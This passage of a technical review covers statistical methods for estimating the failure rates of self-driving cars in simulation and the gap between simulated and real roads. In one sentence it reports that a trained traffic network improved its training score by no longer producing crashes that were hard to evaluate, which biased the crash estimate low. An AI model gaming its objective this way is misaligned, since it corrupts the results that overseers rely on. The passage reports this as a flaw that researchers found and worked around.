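### Failures that the sampler misses

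Suppose the car also fails when x is below −4.75, perhaps because it brakes too hard for pedestrians who step out very slowly. The true p doubles to 2.03 in a million. The testers don't know about these failures, so they still draw from the distribution centred on 4.75, which produces a value below −4.75 only about once in 10²¹ draws. They see none. Their estimate remains about 1.02 in a million, half the true value, and the error they calculate from the weights remains 10%. Running more simulations would shrink the calculated error but wouldn't correct the estimate.

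This estimate is still unbiased, because that requires only that g give some probability to every scenario in which the car can fail, as a normal distribution does. The average over infinitely many runs is correct because, once in 10²¹ draws, a failure would occur with a weight of about 500 trillion or more. Papers on accelerated testing often describe their estimates as unbiased, but an unbiased estimate can still have this error.

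If the testers knew about both regions, they could draw half their scenarios from around each and would again need about 540 runs. If they don't, they can mix other scenarios into the sampler so that every region stays reachable, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* does. In the example, drawing 10% of the scenarios from ordinary traffic keeps every weight below 10. But only 54 of the 540 runs would then come from ordinary traffic, and the chance that at least one of them lands below −4.75 is about one in 18,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of runs. However, Hoeffding-type bounds apply only when the weights have a known maximum, and with a maximum of 10 they would require far more runs than plain sampling.

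### Learning where the failures are

A real traffic scenario has hundreds of variables, so testers cannot find the failures by plotting them on a graph. They can search for failures instead if they have a graded measure of danger. A common measure is the minimum time to collision. At each moment, the simulator calculates how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept their present speed and direction, and the testers record the lowest value in the run. Near misses then indicate which direction to search in.

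The cross-entropy method uses this measure to improve the sampling distribution g in rounds:

1. Draw a few thousand scenarios from the current g, which at the start is the traffic model itself, and run them.
2. Pick out the most dangerous 1%, say, by minimum time to collision.
3. Refit g to these scenarios, using the weights f/g so that the ones that are likelier in real traffic count for more.
4. Repeat until the most dangerous 1% are all failures. Then draw a fresh sample from g and calculate the weighted estimate of p.

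In the example with a single failure region, the top 1% of a standard normal distribution starts at 2.33 and has a mean of 2.67. The top 1% of a distribution centred on 2.67 starts at 5.0, past the failure limit of 4.75. Two rounds are therefore enough to reach failures that occur once in a million runs under plain sampling. The method yields a probability, but testers have to choose a family of distributions for g in advance. Norden and colleagues warn that failure regions in high dimensions are often disconnected, and that the weights become numerically unstable.

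Multilevel splitting needs neither the family of distributions nor the weights. It breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of all runs have a time to collision below 3 seconds, a tenth of those fall below 2 seconds, and so on through six levels, then p is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Testers start with a sample of ordinary scenarios, discard the safest ones, and replace them with copies of the more dangerous ones. They change each copy slightly at random, keeping it consistent with the traffic model and its time to collision below the current level. They then repeat the process at the next level, and estimate p by multiplying together the shares of scenarios that survive each level.

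With N independent scenarios at each level, each of the six shares has a relative variance of 9/N, and these add up to 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 scenarios per level, or about 32,000 runs in all, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. In practice, the copies resemble one another, so testers need more scenarios. Splitting can also miss failures. Norden and colleagues note that the number of scenarios and the size of the random changes limit how many kinds of failure it finds.

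The OpenPilot study defined a failure as a time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about one of 10,000 runs. At that failure rate, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was better for events more common than one in 1,000. The study then fitted a generative model to the failures that splitting had found and used it as the sampling distribution g. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain sampling, even when plain sampling was given extra runs to match those used in the search.

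### Adaptive stress testing

Other search methods find failures without estimating their probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They call estimating the probability important for acceptance and certification.

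Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding a system's most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The method targets likely failures because a tester can nearly always force an unlikely one, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. At each time step, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to maximize a reward, chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a movement by another vehicle. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the system respond, and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The penalty is larger the further the system stayed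 from a collision. After many runs, the program has learned a likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision.

In the worked example with one failure region, the search would settle on x = 4.75, the likeliest failing value. Testers could centre an importance sampler there, but they could not get p from that point alone, because p depends on everything beyond it. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to converge on a single failure.

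Warner and colleagues observed this in the truck software, a commercial product made up of conventional modules. They disturbed the perceived position of a car cutting in ahead of the truck. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random disturbances. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the crashes followed a similar pattern. Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the most dangerous 30% of disturbances and repeated the process. Its disturbances crashed the truck in 3.1% of 300 runs, but they were more likely and more varied. Four of these nine crashes were physically unavoidable, and planner errors caused the other five.

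The 94.6% and 3.1% are shares of runs that the search had steered towards crashes, so neither is a failure probability. But applying the failure-free rule to the 2,000 random runs gives 95% confidence that the truck crashes in at most 0.15% of such cut-ins, under the assumed sensor errors.

### A camera-driven car on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to an end-to-end controller that turned rendered camera images and lidar (laser distance) readings into driving commands. They placed it among five other vehicles on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. To model the traffic, they trained neural networks to imitate drivers in highway videos from the US Department of Transportation, and treated 404 of the network weights as random so that driving styles varied. They also randomised the starting positions, directions and speeds. They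 counted a run as dangerous if the minimum time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, fell below a threshold such as 0.22 seconds.

The sampler learned to box the car in and speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. It produced dangerous events up to 18 times as often as plain sampling. Across all their experiments, O'Kelly and colleagues report a factor of 2 to 20, far below the 180,000 in the one-variable example.

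The factor also leaves out the runs used to train the sampler. In a preliminary experiment with a controller that used only lidar, training the sampler took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Another 100,000 runs then gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous events per million, with a standard error of 8.9. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5. For the camera controller, training took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 more gave an estimate of 5.9 events per 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 1.8. Plain sampling with the same 70,000 runs would have given a standard error of between 3 and 4, so here the method was more precise. Testers can gain more by reusing a sampler on later versions of a controller, provided that those versions fail in the same places.

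For the camera controller, O'Kelly and colleagues report lower estimates from the cross-entropy method than from plain sampling at all four thresholds. At the 0.24-second threshold, the cross-entropy method gave 19 ± 3 events per 100,000 runs and plain sampling gave 43 ± 9. The cross-entropy method would produce such a gap if it missed a region of failures, though chance could also explain it.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

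*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports much larger savings. The sampler controls the surrounding traffic. Every tenth of a second, each simulated vehicle picks an acceleration or a lane change with probabilities taken from recorded driving in Michigan. A neural network changes these probabilities for one vehicle at a time, the one that could most endanger the car under test.

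Interfering so sparingly limits how much the weights vary. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its time steps, and a step at which all vehicles follow their natural probabilities contributes a factor of one. If each of 100 steps raised the average squared weight by 10%, together they would raise it about 14,000-fold.

Training such a network is hard because hardly any moment in traffic affects whether a crash follows. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the more than 99% of moments at which the other vehicles could make no real difference and trained on the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Its training score penalises crashes with large weights, since these inflate the variance. When they trained the network on its own runs, it could improve its score by no longer producing crashes that were difficult to evaluate, and the resulting estimate was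 too low, as in the two-region example. They avoided this error by collecting the training runs with a fixed rule that chose a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

| Setting | Runs needed in natural traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
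| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

All these figures are for estimating the crash rate to within 30%, and they exclude training runs. On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in one run out of 310. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the rate in natural traffic, about one in 6.3 million. Feng and colleagues checked this against 234 million runs in natural traffic, a far more thorough check than most such methods get. But those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so a 20% error in the weighted estimate could have gone unnoticed.

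The track tests are less impressive than their speed-up factors suggest. Feng and colleagues replaced the detailed traffic model with a simpler one because the full version would still have required about 10,000 loops of the track. The car, a Lincoln running the modular driving software Autoware, received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so its cameras did not have to detect them. The experiment therefore did not test perception, the hardest part of an end-to-end controller to check.

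### End-to-end controllers since then

Simulation takes much longer when it includes the cameras. In O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator, runs with rendered images took about 15 times as long as runs without them. Recent work on end-to-end controllers has also aimed at debug testing, in the sense used earlier, rather than at estimating the probability of failure. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests two such controllers, TFv6 and SimLingo (which is built on a language model). The other vehicles react to the controller so that an intended situation, such as a cut-in, actually occurs. The paper then counts how many of five kinds of failure occur in each scenario. *SPHINX* (2026) generates new scenarios from evidence of why a particular learned controller fails, and developers could retrain the controller on them. Neither set of scenarios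 comes with the weights needed to turn a count of failures into a probability.

Probability estimation has advanced more in neighbouring fields. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* applies importance sampling to its learned robot controller, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply it to language model outputs as rare as one in a billion. For an end-to-end car, the 2018 estimate by O'Kelly and colleagues is still a useful reference point. It concerns events that occur in about one in 20,000 runs, which is far more often than human drivers have serious crashes.

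### What the number refers to

Norden and colleagues convert their result for OpenPilot to a rate of one failure per 1,250 miles. To do this, they had to assume distributions for both weather and traffic. They drew the height of the sun uniformly between the horizon and the zenith, and their formula for clouds produces rain in 42% of runs. Glare and rain were the two main causes of failure, so the rate depends heavily on these weather assumptions.

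If testers learn how often it rains on the real road, they can recalculate the weights with the new f without running more simulations, as long as the old runs include enough of every kind of weather. Reweighting cannot correct for what the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. The simulator that Norden and colleagues used had no model of radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to detect the vehicle ahead, so some of the simulated crashes might not have happened on a road. The figure of 1,250 miles is therefore the failure rate of a camera-only OpenPilot under the simulator's physics, in the assumed traffic and weather. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the random error in that figure, but not the error caused by differences between the simulation and a real road.

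## Why is a simulated failure rate not the real one?

Simulation bias is the difference between the failure rate in a simulator and the rate on real roads, and extra runs do not reduce it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this bias misleads testers. A simulator that is easier than the road gives them false confidence, because the real car has failures that the simulated one does not, while a simulator that is harder, or just different, gives false alarms.

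### Images and vehicle dynamics

A simulator calculates each camera image from three-dimensional models, surface textures and light sources. It only roughly reproduces the lens distortion, sensor noise, dirt and worn paint found in real images. These differences may affect a network even when a person would see the same road in both images, because the network learned to steer from whatever patterns in the training images were associated with good driving. Some of these patterns may be fine textures that no person would notice. If the simulator leaves out such a texture, the network can steer better or worse than it would on a real road.

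The simulated car also has to move like the real one. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small test car with its simulated copy under identical steering commands. The copy's turning radius was 14% too small on right turns and 45% too small on left turns. The left turns were probably worse because the calibration data came from right turns.

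### Simulated road users

In the simplest simulators, other vehicles follow fixed paths at fixed times, whatever the car under test does. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, the vehicle behind drives into it, although an attentive human would have braked. In more elaborate simulators the other drivers react, but the designers have to choose how. Drivers who are too patient make a turn across traffic look safer than it is, and drivers who are too aggressive make it look more dangerous.

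*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects counts of simulated crashes for which the car under test was not to blame. Of 192 crashes that a tool called AV-Fuzzer produced, a manual analysis attributed 151 to the other vehicles. With another method, in which vehicles started at random positions and kept a constant speed, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes. These tools make other vehicles cause crashes without regard to how often real drivers do.

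Traffic models trained on recordings of real drivers, like those in the previous section, come closer to real frequencies. But recordings contain few crashes, so the models have little data on the seconds before a crash. The recorded drivers also shared the road with other humans, and might treat a driverless car differently.

### Missing hazards

A simulator contains only the hazards that somebody put into it or that the recordings happened to include. The car in the earlier example fails in about 1.2 of every 100,000 scenarios, mostly because pedestrians step out from behind parked vans. If the simulator's makers forget to include parked vans, the simulated rate is about 0.18 in 100,000, less than a sixth of the real one.

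A simulator can also include a hazard but badly underrepresent it. Li and colleagues note that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used open simulator, contain two roundabouts in total. Randomly chosen test routes will seldom include either one, and will never include a roundabout with a different layout.

### Tuning the car to the simulator

Developers usually improve a controller with the same simulator that they later use to assess it, so the simulator understates the real failure rate by a larger factor as the software gets better. Suppose a car fails in 100 of every million real scenarios. The simulator reproduces the faults behind only 90 of these failures, so the simulated rate is 90 in a million, which is 10% too low. The developers then remove 99% of the failures they can see in simulation. The simulated rate falls to 0.9 in a million and the real rate to 10.9, so the simulator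 now understates the real rate by a factor of about 12.

The work still made the car nine times safer, but a check that found the simulator accurate to within 10% for the old version would be badly misleading for the new one. Retraining a network on simulated images can also improve its simulated performance more than its real performance. For example, if simulated pedestrians all have unnaturally sharp outlines, the network may learn to look for sharp outlines.

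### Why rare failures are so sensitive

Small errors in a simulator matter more for rare failures than for common ones. In the last section's example, the car fails when a normally distributed variable, such as how suddenly a pedestrian steps out, exceeds 4.75. If the standard deviation is 1 in the simulator, the car fails there about once in a million scenarios. If the real standard deviation is 1.1, the car really fails 7.9 times in a million. The same difference makes values above 2 only about one and a half times as likely.

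Testers who estimate a standard deviation from 50 recorded pedestrians have a standard error of about 10%. Raising the standard deviation by that much gives a failure rate of 7.9 in a million, and lowering it by that much gives one in 15 million, which is about 120 times lower. The shape of the distribution matters even more. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, looks much like a normal curve in a small sample, but it makes values more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean about 800 times as likely. A simulator's assumptions can therefore fit ordinary traffic data well and still leave the rate of rare failures almost unknown.

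### Why end-to-end controllers suffer most

The planner in a modular self-driving car takes a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Testers can give it a correct list straight from the simulator, without images, so only the traffic and the vehicle dynamics need to be realistic. They can test the perception module separately on recorded images from real roads.

An end-to-end network has no such list, so testers must supply the whole sensor stream. Recorded video is of limited use because it shows only what the camera saw along the recording car's path. If the network steers differently, the simulator has to generate the images the camera would have seen on the new path. Errors can then build up, because an unrealistic image can lead to a slightly wrong steering command, which puts the car in a position where the next image is even less familiar to the network. Sifakis and Harel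 nevertheless regard simulation and testing as the only feasible way to assess an autonomous system as a whole.

Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) compared an end-to-end controller with a modular one, using a small-scale car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks with obstacles. The end-to-end controller was a network that had learned to steer from 50 laps driven with the real car. The modular controller found obstacles by grouping the points from the depth sensor and then planned a path around them. Both controllers drove on the real track, in a simulated copy, and in two mixed set-ups that used the real car. One mixed set-up used only simulated sensor data, and the other used real sensor data with virtual objects added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

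| Controller and track | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy track | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
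| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

For the end-to-end controller, the simulator produced failures on a track that the real car completed every time, and none in a room where the real car always failed. No single correction factor could fix both errors, because the first overstates the failure rate and the second understates it. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the first error to simulated images that differed too much from the real ones the network had trained on. In the unfamiliar room, the real background was new to the network, and they think the simulator missed the failures because its static visuals did not include this change.

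The modular controller passes a list of objects from perception to its planner, so the planner can be tested separately. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs on the harder track, both in reality and in simulation. The average distance between simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The fault was therefore in perception, and the idealised simulated sensor data had hidden it. They could not run the same check on the end-to-end network, which has no such list. Giving the planner correct lists tests the planner fairly, but that test alone would have missed all four real failures.

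There were few runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. If the true failure rates were equal, a result as lopsided as five failures against none would occur less than 1% of the time, but four of eight against none would occur about 8% of the time and three against none 10%. The runs also repeat a few fixed layouts, so they do not measure the failure rate over varied driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator is not fully photorealistic and that this may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size cars.

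### When simulators disagree

An easier check is to run the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) did this with three lane-keeping networks in the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. In one example, a network driving along a 70-metre road with three bends stays in its lane in Udacity but leaves it in the other two.

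In one study, researchers used a search program to find roads on which a network failed in one of three simulators, then ran a selection of these roads five times in each of the other two. They counted a failure as confirmed only if it occurred in every run. On average, 47% of the failures were confirmed. When the program instead searched for roads on which the network failed in two simulators, the third confirmed 70% of the failures. Confirmation was easier in this second case because the failure had to recur in one remaining simulator instead of two.

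The 47% covers only roads from a search for failures, and nobody re-ran the roads on which the car had passed, so it does not show how often simulators disagree across all roads. The confirmation rule was also strict, since one good run in ten was enough to reject a failure. On 16 simpler roads that Sorokin and colleagues ran beforehand, every network stayed in its lane in all three simulators. They also trained a program to predict disagreements, and it placed them mainly at the boundary between roads that a network handled and roads that it did not. A controller's rare failures probably lie near that boundary too, so agreement on easy roads is weak evidence that simulators would agree about those failures.

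Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than agreement between a simulator and road tests. Udacity and Donkey are both built with the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they can share an error. The best pair of simulators also varied with the network being tested. For two of the networks, 98% or more of the failures found by BeamNG and Donkey together were confirmed in Udacity, but for the remaining network about 26% were.

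Most research on the gap between simulated and real driving does not measure whether tests in the two settings lead to the same conclusion. In a 2026 mapping study, Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of this gap, selected from 4,195 publications. Of the 235, 76% try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. Although 94% report some measurement or validation, only 61 studies report more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study may show that its simulated images look more real without showing that a car fails in the same places in simulation and on the road. Even the 61 studies do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test's conclusion.

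### What a simulated mile is worth

Sifakis goes further than asking for better simulators. 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that he still rejects safety claims based on simulated miles that nobody has related to real ones, and that he also wants companies to state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration behind such figures. He sees a deeper gap in the lack of a theory of coverage, which would show that the tests have included every kind of dangerous situation. Such a theory exists for conventional software, he says, and without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. (Since June 2026, Sifakis has been chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of the robotaxi company CaoCao Mobility, which is building its safety work on an approach he endorses.)

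Li and colleagues give an example of how a mile driven can provide little evidence about a car's safety. Two cars approach a merge at the same speed, and they collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by no more than ten metres. Suppose the other car is equally likely to be anywhere on a 200-metre stretch, centred on the point that is as far from the merge as the first car. The first car will then avoid a collision in nine encounters out of ten, even if it ignores the other car completely. Li and colleagues therefore want testers to count conflicts and their outcomes instead of miles.

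This objection is stronger for simulated miles than for real ones. If a car drives a representative sample of real roads, its easy miles belong in the sample because its passengers will also travel easy miles. The failure-free rule then works without a count of conflicts. In a simulator, the share of easy miles depends on the traffic model, and a developer can add a billion of them at little cost.

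### Rationality and determinacy

A theory of coverage must explain what a passed test proves about untested situations. Li and colleagues identify two properties that a driving system must have for such inferences to hold. A system is rational if, whenever it passes a hard test, it also passes easier versions of that test. It is determinate if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from one starting point, it also passes when started from any state it went through on the way.

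They define difficulty by the options a car has left. One test is at least as hard as another if every safe way of driving through it would also be safe in the other. Take a car that wants to merge from distance x and speed v. Another car is approaching at the speed limit L from distance a, and beyond the merge point, at distance f, stands a stationary vehicle. The merging car can safely go first only if

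T(x, v) ≤ a/L and B(V(x, v)) ≤ f

Here T is the time the car needs to reach the merge point, V is its speed on arrival, and B is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The smallest a and f that satisfy both conditions give the hardest solvable test. A rational car that safely goes first in this test would also do so at all larger distances, so one test near the limit could replace thousands.

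Li and colleagues tried this on eight openly available driving systems, four modular and four end-to-end, in merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. They also checked whether each system was determinate when it simply braked or accelerated.

| System | Type | Failed an easier test after passing a harder one (share of test cases) | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
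|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | 3.9% in lane changes | no | no |
| Autoware | modular | none found | no | no |
| Carla | modular | none found | no | no |
| LGSVL | modular | none found | yes | no |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 1.7% in merges, 3.8% in lane changes | no | no |
| MILE | end-to-end | 7.3% at traffic lights | no | no |
| Transfuser | end-to-end | 4.2% in merges | no | no |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | 4.9% in merges | no | no |

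Five of the eight systems were therefore irrational, including all four end-to-end ones. Apollo also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merge tests. In one merge, LMDrive went ahead of an approaching car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited, although the second car should have made no difference.

A rational system can still be dangerous. At intersections with traffic lights, LGSVL failed on safety from all four starting states, however far away the other vehicles were. The most common failure was misjudging the point at which to stop waiting and go, which is not a form of irrationality either. Transfuser did this in 71.5% of tests at intersections with yield signs. Li and colleagues placed their tests around the critical distances, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving.

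When Apollo started braking at 27.5 metres per second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed from that speed in a run where it started braking at 30. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. The Carla system accelerated safely through an intersection ahead of an approaching car. Li and colleagues then restarted the system from a state it had passed through in that run, with the other car where it had been at that moment. This time the system accelerated less, and the two cars collided.

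Part of this may come from describing a state by positions and speeds alone. A controller that remembers its recent inputs or commands also has an internal state, which a restart erases. But this does not justify counting the intermediate states as covered, since the car may reach the same position and speed on the road with a different history.

For such systems, a claim of 100% scenario coverage shows only that the car passed the cases it was tested on. Sifakis says in the interview that driving consists of about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify separately, but that they must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Li and colleagues want developers to design for rationality and determinacy from the start, though they find it hard to imagine how to guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system. Random sampling requires neither property, because the failure-free rule supports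 no conclusion about any individual untested case.

### Finding real faults in an imperfect simulator

Testers can still learn a lot from a simulator whose failure rate is wrong. To find a fault, they need the simulator to be right about only one situation. They can then confirm the fault on a test track or by reading the code. If a team checks 100 simulated crashes and only 20 turn out to be real, it has still found 20 real failures without endangering anyone on a public road. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) recommend using pure simulation for early and broad testing, then replaying the critical cases with the real car in partly simulated surroundings.

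This reply addresses false alarms but not failures that never appear in the simulator, such as those of the modular car on the harder track, because nobody knows to check them.

How testers should look for faults is also an open question. Zhao and colleagues compare scenario-based testing to partition testing, a software method in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes and try at least one from each. Mile-based testing corresponds to random testing. Software researchers never proved that partition testing is generally better at finding faults than random testing, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better at improving a car's safety.

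In the earlier model with a single fault, chosen scenarios do better only if they expose the fault more often than random ones. With two faults, which method does better can also depend on the number of tests. Suppose that one fault causes a failure in one of 1,000 random scenarios, but only one in 10,000 chosen scenarios exposes it because the experts consider that kind of driving easy. The other fault causes a failure in one of a million random scenarios, and one in ten chosen scenarios exposes it. If every discovered fault is repaired, the expected failure rate after 1,000 random tests is 369 in a million. After 1,000 chosen tests it is 905 in a million, even though these tests have almost certainly found the rarer fault. After 100,000 tests, chosen scenarios do better, with an expected failure rate of 0.05 in a million compared with 0.9 for random ones.

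Simulation bias changes this comparison again if a third fault causes a failure in one of 100,000 real scenarios but never appears in the simulator. After 100,000 chosen tests in the simulator, the real failure rate would still be about 10 in a million, almost all from this fault. Testing the same number of random scenarios on real roads would reduce it to 4.6 in a million. At 30 seconds per scenario, one car could drive them in 35 days, but its failures would happen in real traffic.

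## How much real testing does it take to trust a simulator?

Testers have to drive real cars to find out how inaccurate a simulator is. Ideally, a few hundred real scenarios would justify relying on millions of simulated ones. Whether they do depends mainly on how rare failures are and on whether testers run the same scenarios both in the simulator and with real cars.

### Comparing two failure rates

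Suppose testers run some scenarios on the road and others in the simulator, and calculate the share of failures in each. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between these two estimates into three parts:

simulated estimate − real estimate = (simulated estimate − true simulated rate) + (true simulated rate − true real rate) + (true real rate − real estimate)

The middle bracket is the simulation bias. The other two are sampling errors, which shrink as testers run more scenarios. Testers see only the sum of all three, so if the two estimates agree, the bias may be small, or a sampling error may happen to cancel it.

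Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers choose a tolerance in advance, and the simulator qualifies if the two estimates differ by less than this tolerance with a probability of, say, 95%. In their example, a failure is a near miss and the tolerance is 0.02, or two percentage points.

| Stage | Near misses on the road | Near misses in the simulator | Probability that the difference is within 0.02 |
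|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83%, fail |
| More simulated runs | the same 500 | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91%, fail |
| Improved simulator | the same 500 | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95%, pass |

For the first comparison, the observed difference is −0.0115 and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution with this mean and standard error has 83% of its area between −0.02 and 0.02. The 500 road scenarios contribute 86% of the variance, so extra simulation hardly helps. The probability rose from 83% to 91% mainly because the larger simulated sample happened to have a higher share of near misses. If that share had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have risen only to 84%, and even unlimited simulation would have raised it only to 85%.

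Once the simulator has passed, Zhao and colleagues run it 50,000 times and count 1,415 near misses, which gives a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.0269 to 0.0298 for the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 real scenarios give an estimate of 0.034, which lies outside that interval, and a 95% interval of about 0.018 to 0.050. To apply the simulator's interval to the road, testers would have to widen it by at least the tolerance of 0.02 on each side. The resulting interval, 0.007 to 0.050, is wider than the one from the real scenarios alone.

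Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that testers need further evidence before they use the simulated results to assess the car, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models. They leave the Bayesian argument that would combine this evidence with the test results to future work. (The abstract of Zhao and colleagues' conference version goes further and presents the criterion as ensuring that safety claims based on simulation are statistically defensible. Another version calls it a first step.)

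### When the road sample contains no failures

Near misses in 3.4% of scenarios are common enough to count. But if a car fails once in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios will contain no failure about 95% of the time. A simulator in which the car never fails will then match the road results exactly, so the calculated standard error is zero and the simulator passes at any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are very rare, a small sample will usually contain none, and the procedure may then certify a simulator with a similar inaccuracy. They add that the normal approximation no longer works in such cases.

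A fixed tolerance can also be too loose. If the car had five near misses in the 500 road scenarios, a simulator that showed none would still pass at a tolerance of 0.02. Zhao and colleagues note that the relative error often matters more in a safety argument. To show with 95% confidence that the simulated rate is within 20% of the real one, the testers need about 96 real failures, even if simulation is unlimited and the two estimates match exactly. Kalra and Paddock needed as many to estimate the death rate to within 20%, so the testers could estimate the real failure rate that precisely without a simulator. At one failure in 10,000 scenarios, observing 96 failures would take about 960,000 scenarios on the road.

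A pass is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. Testers compare every improved version of the simulator with the same road sample, so repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. The overall rates can also agree while the failures differ, for example if the simulated car has its near misses at junctions and the real car has them in rain. Zhao and colleagues would also like to treat hazards that the simulator misses differently from false alarms, because missed hazards are far worse.

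The criterion is more useful for rejecting simulators than for accepting them. If a simulator fails it, either the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample is unrepresentative, and testers should find out which before they rely on the simulator or the sample.

### Running the same scenarios in both places

Testers learn more from each real scenario if they also reproduce it in the simulator. They can then use the pairs to correct a much larger set of simulated results:

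corrected estimate = average of many simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over n pairs

Each result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the simulator is too lenient, the real results in the pairs are higher on average than the simulated ones, and the second term adds the missing failures. The correction is right on average, however bad the simulator is, if the pairs and the additional simulated scenarios come from the same operational profile.

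In a variant of the near-miss example, the testers reproduce all 500 road scenarios in the simulator. Twelve of the 17 real near misses also occur there, along with three that did not occur on the road. The road rate is therefore higher than the simulated rate by (5 − 3)/500, or 0.004. If the 50,000 additional runs give a rate of 0.0283, adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.0323. Its standard error is 0.0057, compared with 0.0081 for the road sample alone. Without the simulator, the testers would need about 1,000 road scenarios for the same precision.

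The gain comes from pairing each real test with a simulation of the same scenario. If the road sample happens to contain unusually many hard scenarios, it raises the real and simulated results together, and most of the effect disappears when the testers subtract one from the other. With separate samples, the effect would remain in the difference.

Statisticians have two closely related methods of this kind. Prediction-powered inference began as a way to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few checked answers, for instance when a program classifies galaxies and people label a small share of the images. The method of control variates multiplies the simulated results by a weight, which testers choose to make the variance as small as possible. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the corrected estimate with the best weight:

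variance = (V/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

Here V is the variance of a single real result, n the number of pairs, k the number of additional simulated scenarios, and ρ the correlation between real and simulated results. Without a simulator, the variance would be V/n. If ρ is 0.8 and k is very large, the last bracket falls to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so testers need up to 64% fewer real tests. The next table applies the formula to an estimate that would otherwise take 1,000 real tests.

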